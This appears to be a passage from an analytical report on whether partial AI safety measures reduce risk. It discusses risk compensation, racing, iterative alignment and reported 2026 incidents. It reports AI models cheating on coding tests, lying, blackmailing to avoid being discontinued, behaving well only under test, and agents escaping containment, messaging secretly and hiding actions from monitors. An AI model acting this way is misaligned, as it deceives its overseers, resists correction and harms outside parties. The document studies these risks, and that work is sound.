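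Safety work can raise the total risk only if fear of an accident is holding the developer back. A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected that AI companies were not showing such restraint and perhaps never would, in which case safety work just makes people safer. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024 but thought this might well change. OpenAI has since paused a major training run and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems. Companies are now showing some restraint, and better safety results could lead them to abandon it.

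The same reader pointed out that much safety work also helps people agree on how large the risks are. Such agreement makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic company will go ahead when the others would wait. Trammell likewise suggests telling decision-makers about risks they have underestimated, for example by testing models for dangerous behaviour.

### Taxis, seat belts and levees

Researchers have looked for risk compensation on the roads for half a century, with mixed results. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment that American law required in new cars, such as seat belts. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without it. Peltzman found that this benefit was almost entirely offset and that the rules had not reduced deaths overall. Some of his data suggested that they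 had saved people inside cars at the expense of pedestrians.

A study of Munich taxis also found a complete offset. In *Improved safety through technical measures?* (1994), Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared taxis with anti-lock brakes to similar taxis without them. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents, and their drivers drove less carefully.

Studies of seat-belt laws have been more encouraging. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) and found that wearing seat belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government's road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant evidence that seat belts made drivers careless.

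Slate's *The insidious idea about “safety” that keeps putting us in danger* is more critical of risk compensation, saying that tests of the theory usually give ambiguous results or contradict it. It describes how American motorcycle associations lobbied against compulsory helmets in the 1970s, helped by the theory's growing popularity. Anyone who objects to a safety rule can claim that people will cancel out its benefits by taking more risks, so the claim needs evidence in each case.

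Trammell accepts that many studies have found little or no risk compensation but thinks they may miss part of it. Drivers may take years to notice that cars have become safer and change their habits, and speed limits may change later still. He also repeats a well-known thought experiment: if seat belts were illegal and every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest, people would surely drive more carefully.

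The offset probably depends on how much people gain by taking more risk. Trammell reports that the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where driving slightly faster can win a race. An ordinary driver who speeds may save only a few minutes.

Property owners can gain a great deal by building on land that a levee protects. After a hurricane in 1965, the US government planned stronger defences for New Orleans. Raymond Burby reports in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) that 79% of the benefits used to justify the project were to come from new development that the protection would make possible. The defences failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

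New building behind a levee can offset part of the reduction in average flood losses and make the worst flood more damaging than it was before the levee. Suppose 100 houses stand on a plain that floods once in ten years, for an average of ten flooded houses a year. A levee cuts floods to one in 100 years, and people build until there are 500 houses. The average falls to five a year, but a single flood now floods five times as many houses. If people build until there are 2,000 houses, the average rises to 20 a year, double what it was before the levee.

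AI companies are more like racing drivers and property developers than like ordinary drivers who wear seat belts, because they pay close attention to safety results and can earn a great deal by releasing a more capable model. This is a reason to expect them to offset some of the benefit of a safety measure by taking more risk, but Trammell knew of no attempt to measure this effect in AI. The road studies don't support assuming that it would usually cancel the whole benefit.

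### Safety improvements in a race

Safety work can speed up a race even if nobody feels safer. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* considers someone who does work that an AI company would otherwise have paid another person to do equally well. The company saves the money and will probably spend most of it on racing faster. This applies less to work that reduces catastrophic risks but has little commercial value.

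Rivals also change how much risk each competitor will accept. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries developing the same dangerous technology. Each can wait, use a cautious version or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives a country a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A country that waits long enough may learn to use the technology with no risk.

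A disaster lowers each country's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one country starts ahead. The cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a country uses it.

If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, the countries can settle into a safe pattern in which neither uses the technology while one is ahead, and both use the cautious version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17%, both use the powerful version throughout. The model's rules therefore imply that if researchers reduce this risk from 25% to 15%, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%. Any further reduction lowers that chance, because the countries have no more dangerous version to switch to.

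This is a theoretical result for chosen numbers, and the 4% assumes that the countries settle on the safest pattern available. Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety improvements more likely to help, because bitter rivals already hold back less. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that countries choose that one. They do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful. Reducing enmity never raises the lowest achievable risk in their model.

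### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Risk compensation could explain the change, but one would then expect Anthropic to have argued that its safeguards had become good enough to make the promise unnecessary.

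Anthropic (2026) gave different reasons. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed the thresholds in its policy. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

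Anthropic added that American politics had turned against regulation and that one company alone might not be able to meet the strictest safety requirements. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also told *TIME* that promising to stop made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

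Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It now has separate commitments that apply when it can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions.

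The case is better evidence of pressure from competitors than of risk compensation, although companies do not always give all their reasons and Anthropic does say that it met its earlier requirements at a reasonable cost. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

The case also shows why it is hard in practice to keep developers out of the dangerous valley. A rule that forbids release above a 2% risk is easy to write, but Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether its models had crossed much less exact thresholds. A company can also drop a voluntary rule whenever it chooses.

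### The climber who is certain to fall

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), argue that a safety measure can do harm by delaying a failure. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She has climbed four feet and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but with the chalk she may fall from high enough to die.

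Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious AI safety failure will happen. They suggest counting events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power at which we should expect the first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

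It follows that people should not take safety measures that have this effect. Cappelen and colleagues present this conclusion as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds it repugnant to say which premise is false. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time and a lock doesn't help burglars become more capable.

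The first premise makes a large difference. Suppose that without a safety measure AI is certain to fail now, causing 1 unit of harm. With the measure, any failure comes later and causes eight units. If failure is still certain, the measure multiplies the harm by eight. But if the chance that AI ever fails is now p, the expected harm is 8p, which is less than 1 whenever

p < 1/8.

A measure that cuts the chance of failure to 10% therefore reduces the expected harm to 0.8, while one that cuts it only to 50% raises the expected harm to 4. This calculation leaves out the benefits people would enjoy from AI before it failed, and counting them would make a delay more attractive.

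The second premise also has a limit. If a failure would already kill everyone, delaying it may not make it worse, and it gives people extra years. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a greatest possible harm, the argument stops applying once a failure would cause that harm. They doubt there is one, since an AI system might enslave and torture people instead of killing them.

### Optimism and mitigation

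Cappelen and colleagues call people who reject the first premise optimists. On this view, safety can improve fast enough that a serious failure may never happen. If the possible harm keeps growing, the chance of failure has to fall faster than the harm grows.

For example, suppose a failure this year would cause 1 unit of harm and the figure doubles every year. The chance of failure is 10% this year and falls by three quarters each year after that. The expected harm is then at most

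0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2,

and the total chance of failure is below 14%. If the chance of failure only halves each year, every future year adds at least 0.08 to the expected harm, so the total grows without limit for as long as the harm keeps doubling.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can keep up. Safety depends on what they call bottlenecks, which are fallible people and equipment such as regulators, programmers and emergency switches. Near-perfect safety also requires much finer control than causing damage does. And if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, random fluctuations may sometimes put the danger ahead, and a brief lapse does more harm as AI becomes more powerful. These are reasons for concern about high-powered AI, but they do not show that failure is certain.

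People who favour mitigation expect failures and try to make them less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug when people know that an AI system is about to infect someone. They doubt that mitigation would be enough in a catastrophe caused by very powerful AI, because undoing widespread damage is often harder than causing it, and deaths cannot be undone.

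Mitigation might also change when failures happen. Suppose a failure would cause two units of harm in year one, and that this harm doubles each year. A failure that is certain to happen in year three then causes eight units. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely to happen in year one or year five instead, the average date is the same, but the expected harm rises to 17 units because a failure in year five would cause 32.

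Even so, a single measure can both prevent failures and make them less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues imagine fixing handles to the rock face, which make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she does. They accept that the handles could be a good idea even if she climbs higher. Limiting what an AI system can access may also do both.

### Does the first failure end the climb?

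The argument has drawn little published criticism so far. The University of Hong Kong's record of the paper lists no citations in Scopus, a database of academic research. One informal reply, on LessWrong, is that the argument overlooks the measure many safety advocates most want, a pause in AI development. A pause keeps the climber near the ground, so it avoids the third premise. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument could support banning some kinds of AI research.

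Other critics, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, object to judging a safety measure by the first failure alone. Some think AI's benefits could outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that those benefits are speculative and that every possible benefit has a harmful counterpart. In their example, an AI system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

Another holist reply is that later failures matter too. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should obviously save the village.

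Cappelen and colleagues accept this reasoning when the later attacks are certain and saving the village does not affect them. They doubt that AI meets these conditions. An attack on the village might lead the town to protect itself. Similarly, safety measures that make AI look safe might attract investment that brings a final catastrophe closer.

Refusing the chalk therefore makes sense only if an early fall would stop the climber from going higher, or at least make her more careful. If she would climb again as before, she could still suffer the worse fall later, and the refusal would only have added an earlier injury. Likewise, withholding a partial alignment solution makes sense only if developers would change course after a small failure.

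## Can developers learn from failures before one becomes catastrophic?

Cappelen's climber falls only once, but AI companies release a new model every few months and can study what went wrong with the last one. Supporters of partial solutions argue that developers therefore don't need a complete solution at the start. In their view, each model misbehaves in small ways, its developers learn why, and the next model is better.

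### Release, failure and repair

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, describes this process in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). The first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning alarmed him. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most such models would blackmail people who planned to discontinue them. In 2025, he wrote an internal memo about the danger, but he now says its warnings have not held up.

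Anthropic's main measure of alignment is an automated audit in which one AI system tries to get the model to misbehave and another judges the result. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the company's models from May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Leike's main lesson is that simple repairs work. To deal with "agentic misalignment", which includes the blackmail, his colleagues made example answers, training prompts and data for a reward model. The problem fell to almost zero with Sonnet 4.5 and was still that low when he wrote.

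The models might have scored better only because they recognised the audits. Leike thinks this effect was minor. While preparing Opus 4.5, his colleagues removed a dataset that had made the model suspicious of tests, and it became less suspicious and less misaligned. Its behaviour would probably have got worse if it had been behaving well only for the test. He cannot speak for other companies' models, and he accepts that developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. He also says it would be easy to make an equally capable but evil version of Claude.

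Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he describes today's models as nice but somewhat naive. In one test, an AI trading agent made an illegal trade on inside information, but he thinks its managers had hinted that it should. Clear instructions could push the rate of such misbehaviour close to 0% or 100%. He also cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity. The model could have learned to fool the detector, but its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%.

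Garriga-Alonso's main argument for optimism is that people can fail at alignment many times and still recover. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he doubts that any single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Models need enormous investment, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far gained capabilities smoothly.

David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British research programme on using mathematical proof to make AI safe, has also become more optimistic. In January 2026, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. He had once believed that a machine could become extremely capable without learning anything about human values, because the Go program AlphaGo Zero beat its predecessor without studying any human games. But language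 models start from human writing. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, he argues that the most efficient way to make them good at strategy also teaches them nearly all human concepts, including moral ones.

Dalrymple expects the market to help too. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that different kinds of bad behaviour are connected inside a model, so a misaligned model will visibly misbehave, as o3 did by lying. He adds that misaligned products sell badly. This gives companies a reason to fix faults that customers notice and dislike, but it may also give them a reason to keep a fault such as flattery, which many customers enjoy. Dalrymple makes an exception for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in capability that breaks a system's alignment.

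Much of Dalrymple's evidence comes from long conversations with models, and he says he cannot pass it on to others. Gabriel Alfour, who debated him, replies that models regularly lie to him and contradict themselves when a question is reworded. Dalrymple agrees that they often try to deceive their users. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026), he calls a risk of 5–8% unacceptable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also thinks safe AI is possible. But according to Transformer, he has said that companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

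### Can each model help align the next?

Leike wants to build a model that is as good as human experts at alignment research and that people trust to do it, rather than have people align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, by themselves. Experts could still check the model's work because it would be in their own field, and the model could then help align more capable systems. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, managers in alignment research said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

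Garriga-Alonso likewise expects each aligned model to help supervise and align the next. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly argues that an AI about as capable as people would only have to build a slightly more capable successor that it could still trust, much as people had just done, rather than align a superintelligence straight away. Such an AI might also find a network's internal activity easier to interpret than people do.

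Suppose each generation of AI has a fixed chance of producing an aligned successor, and nobody can recover from a misaligned one. Then a long chain of successors stays aligned only if every step succeeds.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that 10 steps succeed | Chance that 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Learning from failures can make a chain of alignment steps much more likely to succeed. If 10% of steps go wrong, but developers notice and repair nine in ten of these failures, only 1% of steps fail for good. The chance that all ten steps in a chain succeed then rises from 35% to 90%. It also helps if each generation is better at alignment than the last. If the first step has a 10% chance of failing and that chance halves at every step, the total chance of failure stays below 20%, however long the chain is.

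Errors can also accumulate. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, alignment researcher Seth Herd warns that models are better at sounding right than at being right, so AI-written alignment research could be convincing but wrong. Leike reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising models in difficult tasks whose results are hard to judge. He thinks researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing parts of alignment research where they can measure progress.

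Dalrymple proposes compensating for unreliable individual systems by having many of them work together. If 20 AI systems each have a one in 1,000 chance of turning against their users on any day, he says, a majority will never do so at once. If the systems fail independently, the chance of that happening is about two in 10^28 per day. But if a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that affects all 20, they will all turn against their users at once on one day in 10,000, a risk of about 4% a year. Dalrymple thinks that giving the systems different written instructions would probably make them diverse enough, though different underlying models would be better.

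### What has to go right

Suppose an AI coding assistant deletes a customer's files. The customer complains and restores the files from a backup. The company discovers that it had rewarded the assistant for finishing quickly, so it changes the training, and later versions stop deleting files. The company could learn from this mistake because four conditions held:

1. Somebody noticed the failure.
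2. The people affected could survive it and recover.
3. Later models would have failed in a similar way.
4. The company acted on what it learned.

If any of these conditions is missing, developers may learn nothing useful from a failure. They may never hear of it, or fix something that has little to do with the next failure. Critics of trial and error have focused on the first three conditions.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is mostly about failures that nobody notices in time. Wentworth reasons that if trial and error can solve alignment, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk should work on the cases where it can't. In one of his examples, a software executive pays programmers a bonus for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard, which they can earn by making the software fail silently.

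Suppose the software makes 100 errors a week and reports 80 of them. The programmers fix half of the reported errors and hide the other half. The dashboard falls from 80 errors to zero, but customers still encounter 60 errors a week. The executive sees complete success when errors have fallen by only 40%, and has no information about what to fix next.

Wentworth thinks human feedback does the same thing to AI, because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters. He therefore calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods. Leike's results suggest that this judgment is too sweeping, since his team's repairs also improved scores on audits that search for new kinds of misbehaviour. But Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment supports Wentworth's worry, because safety training repaired the model's behaviour in conversation but not in agentic tasks.

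A post on the Redwood Research blog, co-written by Westover and Khandelwal, describes how hidden failures could build up even if developers corrected every failure they detected. Suppose 10% of a company's well-behaved AI agents drift into misbehaviour each month. The company detects and corrects nine in ten of them but never notices the rest, so it loses 1% of its well-behaved agents every month. After a year, 11% of its agents are misaligned, and after five years, 45% are. Better detectors would slow this process, but to stop it, the company must prevent the drift or keep improving detection faster than new failures escape it.

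Sometimes people do not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, then sharing the design without asking whether anyone could turn it into a bomb. Feedback was slow in the real case of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the harm. Asking another AI for a warning may not help someone who cannot check the answer. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder could not easily tell whether an adviser was right that a strange powder would explode.

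However, trial and error can be partly effective. Its feedback ranges from fast and clear to slow and vague, and researchers can often improve it. For example, by building misaligned models on purpose, they can study failures that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Wentworth's advice to concentrate on the hardest cases also assumes that somebody will deal with the easier ones.

### The first critical attempt

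Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at some point a failure will no longer be survivable. Developers can experiment on weak systems because people can switch off a misaligned one and try again. But one day they will run a system powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop it. If that system is misaligned, they will not get a second try, so they have to align it on the first attempt, using methods that people could test only on weaker systems.

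A long record of successful repairs does not refute the claim, which allows for any number of earlier failures. The important question is how much those repairs teach developers about the first system that could win. If each new model is 10% more capable than the last, developers will already have studied one with at least 91% of the critical capability. If each is ten times as capable as the last, the best model they have studied may have only a tenth of it. Garriga-Alonso's case therefore relies heavily on smooth progress. In a debate with him, Simon Lermen replied that people may still get only one shot and that current methods are too weak to scale.

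Gradual progress in AI capabilities does not guarantee that developers can learn from failures before one becomes catastrophic. A misaligned model far too weak to seize power could still do lasting damage by sabotaging the research meant to align its successor. The critical mistake would then come before the catastrophe, and it might look like an ordinary research result. A small increase in capability can also lead to a large change in behaviour, just as a prisoner may behave very well until he is strong enough to break down the door.

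*Giving AIs safe motivations*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), who now works at Anthropic, describes this step more exactly. It divides the situations an AI could face into safe inputs, where the AI has no real chance of succeeding if it turns against people, and dangerous inputs, where it does. An AI that answers questions on an isolated computer is on safe inputs. The same AI would be on dangerous inputs if it controlled enough computers and money that nobody could stop it.

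Developers need the AI to refuse to go rogue on dangerous inputs, but they cannot safely test whether it will refuse. If they give it a real opportunity to go rogue and it does, the test has caused the disaster. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". The rule of three puts an upper limit on the failure rate after a run of tests with no failures, but that limit does not cover dangerous inputs if the tests included none.

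Carlsmith breaks the task into four steps:

1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, using accurate tests.
2. Make sure that it is not faking this good behaviour to mislead people about what it would do on dangerous inputs.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of safe input to another, until there is good reason to be confident about the dangerous ones.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

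The second step matters so much because it affects how much developers can learn from experiments. If the AI is not trying to mislead anyone, they can study similar changes on a small scale. For example, they might train it only on short tasks and then test whether it still follows instructions on long ones. Something new could still go wrong on dangerous inputs, but the AI would not be hiding it. If the AI is faking, each experiment may just give it more practice at faking. Carlsmith thinks the first three steps all involve deep problems and hopes that AI will do much of the scientific work. He does not claim the four steps are a solution and says he is unsure whether they even count as a plan.

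### The Hugging Face incident

Developers had plenty of failures to learn from in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI mainly blames an internal research model, about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, that was running with reduced safeguards. The agents communicated without permission, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems, although none of this was the purpose of their tasks.

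Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, and its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face could later reconstruct more than 17,000 events. This gave investigators a detailed record, but a more capable system might have left them much less evidence.

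It is harder to say whether people noticed the failure in time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But OpenAI's technical report describes earlier problems, with agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July.

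Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs like these and failed to act on them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. More than two months passed between the first signs and the break-in. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 only eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5. At that pace, a developer could build a new model before understanding what was wrong with the old one.

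This counts against the idea that small failures will prompt repairs before large ones happen. The small failures came first and resembled the later one closely enough to be useful warnings. OpenAI had the evidence but did not grasp its importance until the agents had harmed another company. The weakest point in July was the company's response, which better alignment research alone would not have fixed.

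OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to analyse the incident. Their 91-page report, published in August, concentrated on how the agents had worked together through a secret messaging board. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This period included many of the key events but not the warning signs in May, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of those signs.

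### The pauses and the model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI responded much more forcefully after July than it had in May. But in September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It was the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The July repairs did not prevent another escape, although this one was less serious.

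During the pause, OpenAI deliberately looked for failures by having teams of AI agents attack its strengthened defences in a monitored setting. The agents found unknown flaws in software and mistakes in the company's own settings, which let them leave their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired what they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

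OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A route that takes more effort may still exist. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) also points out that models in development may not have finished their alignment training, so containment has to work even if a model is not aligned.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version at the time. Users therefore remained exposed for months and could protect themselves only after OpenAI reported the danger and the developers released updated versions.

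On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI had also been reviewing its models' past activity, and by then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This suggests that the company found many failures only when it reviewed past activity, although the number does not show how serious each case was.

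The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example from 2026 of the process working as its supporters describe. OpenAI found the model's misbehaviour in its own tests before release, without anyone outside the company being harmed, and gave up a commercial launch.

The same case also gives reason to doubt that alignment will improve steadily, because a newer model from a leading company was worse aligned than the one before it. Dalrymple thinks Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were also steps in the wrong direction, before a later model recovered. Such setbacks do little damage as long as developers can detect them. OpenAI detected its model's misalignment because the model misbehaved during tests. If the model had behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested, OpenAI might have released it. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes act on a failure even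 when it loses a lot by doing so, but weaker evidence that it can find the failures that matter most.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, has written that the risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, Transformer reports. He thinks political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety could bring the risk down to 7%.

### Crash tests and vacuum tubes

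The writer Richard Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already “Solving” Alignment?*, finds the July incident much less alarming than many commentators did. He thinks most of the worrying AI incidents came from tests with safeguards removed, which he compares to crash-testing cars without seat belts, airbags or automatic brakes. Many dummies would be destroyed, but testers would learn little about the safety of the cars people drive. He also argues that the risks of dangerous technologies usually become clear quickly, as they did when people began to die in cars, trains and aeroplanes.

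Hanania is right that a model with its safeguards removed should misbehave more than a finished product. But a crash test destroys only the dummies and the car, whereas OpenAI's test harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. Developers also need to run dangerous tests on unfinished models, so safety during those tests matters as well as the safety of the finished product. And although early accidents taught engineers to build safer cars, leaded petrol harmed people for decades before anyone dealt with it. A misaligned AI that was waiting for a better opportunity would be more like leaded petrol than a car crash, because the problem could go unnoticed for a long time.

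Liron Shapira (2026), in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, expects the lessons from today's models to become worthless. He compares current safety research to psychoanalysis, because researchers study the quirks and apparent personality of particular models. Early computer engineers had to think about how vacuum tubes behaved, but nobody predicts what a modern program will do by studying the electricity in its transistors. Shapira thinks the quirks of today's AI will likewise stop mattering once systems become very good at steering events towards a goal. Researchers would then need to know how to control such systems in general, and he says almost nobody is working on that.

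Shapira does not discuss the July incident, and his argument does not depend on it. He could accept that OpenAI had repaired every flaw it found and still deny that the repairs would help with a superintelligence. But his comparison with computers is only an analogy. A modern computer still does what its program tells it to do, despite its better hardware, and training might likewise still determine which goals a very capable AI pursues.

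Shapira also accepts that studying today's models can help people predict the next couple of generations, and Leike's plan may not need much more than that. Leike wants such studies to remain useful until people have an AI alignment researcher they can trust, and he believes one is already in sight. If it arrives within those generations, it could work on the general problem that Shapira says is being neglected. If it takes longer, developers may have to rely on it when their reasons for trusting it are no longer good.

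## How does the danger change with the difficulty of alignment?

Leike's hope that each model can help align the next assumes that alignment can be solved through steady work, and Shapira expects that it can't. Nobody knows who is right, and the case against partial solutions depends on the answer. A method that is only a partial solution if Shapira is right could be a full one if Leike is, so clean test results that we should distrust in the first case could be trustworthy in the second.

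### From the steam engine to P versus NP

In 2023, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph that compares the difficulty of AI safety with that of better-known projects. The scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. P versus NP is an open question in computer science about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

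These projects differ in kind as well as size. The American government could speed up the Moon landings with money and people, but those can't guarantee a proof about P versus NP, which may depend on an idea that no one has had yet.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how difficult alignment could be. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as human feedback and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate case, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so they must not build it.

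Anthropic warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs of a pessimistic scenario could be sudden and hard to spot. It therefore says it should assume it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has enough evidence that it is not. Clean test results on current models cannot supply that evidence if both kinds of scenario would produce them.

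Sammy Martin turned Olah's graph into a more detailed scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Each level gives the method that would be enough to align transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to reshape society).

| Level | What would be enough | Why anything less falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without plainly bad goals | – |
| 2 | Human feedback | Crude instructions leave unusual cases uncovered |
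| 3 | AI feedback as well, as in Constitutional AI | Human feedback is not clear or rich enough |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they cannot check alone | Systems learn to please human judges |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI researchers have improved | People cannot develop good enough oversight by themselves |
| 6 | Oversight that also reads a system's internal activity | Systems can deceive even a perfect judge of behaviour |
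| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Systems hide their aims from tools that read their internals |
| 8 | A theory worked out in advance | A sudden jump in ability defeats the earlier methods |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | Nobody can align deep learning systems |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

Above difficulty level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment. Martin assumes that a system which understands its situation and gets perfect marks from human judges has probably learned to predict those judges instead of learning the intended goal. Above level 7, he assumes a "sharp left turn", after which developers can no longer experiment safely.

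The order of the levels is Martin's judgement, and he accepts that reading a network's internals may prove easier than scalable oversight. A more capable system may also need methods from a higher level. In 2023, he thought that GPT-4 needed methods between levels 2 and 3, which was about where developers' methods stood. He thought its successor might need level 5. Developers would then have to keep improving their methods to keep up with their own products.

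An alignment method that eventually stops working could still be enough if it first aligned a system that reduced the danger in some other way, for example by doing alignment research, as Leike hopes. People can therefore disagree about how difficult alignment is because they disagree about how capable that first helpful system has to be.

Martin argues that a method too weak for the actual difficulty of alignment still makes a system look aligned in the short term, and often makes it more useful and easier to sell. At best, such a method takes effort away from better work, and at worst it speeds up AI development while concealing misaligned behaviour. He thinks this explains why some researchers regard everyone more optimistic than themselves as merely making AI more capable.

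### Would anyone notice that the method was too weak?

Whether a method is strong enough and whether people would see it fail are separate questions. Alignment might be as hard as P versus NP, but if every attempt to align a powerful system produced a machine that openly disobeyed, few companies would want to release one. A much easier problem can be harder to detect. A model that misbehaves only when someone mentions fishing could pass all its developers' tests, even though they might repair it quickly if they knew about the cue.

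| The method is | What testers see | What people are likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| strong enough | clean results | rely on it, correctly |
| too weak, and fails openly | misbehaviour | hold back or look for something better |
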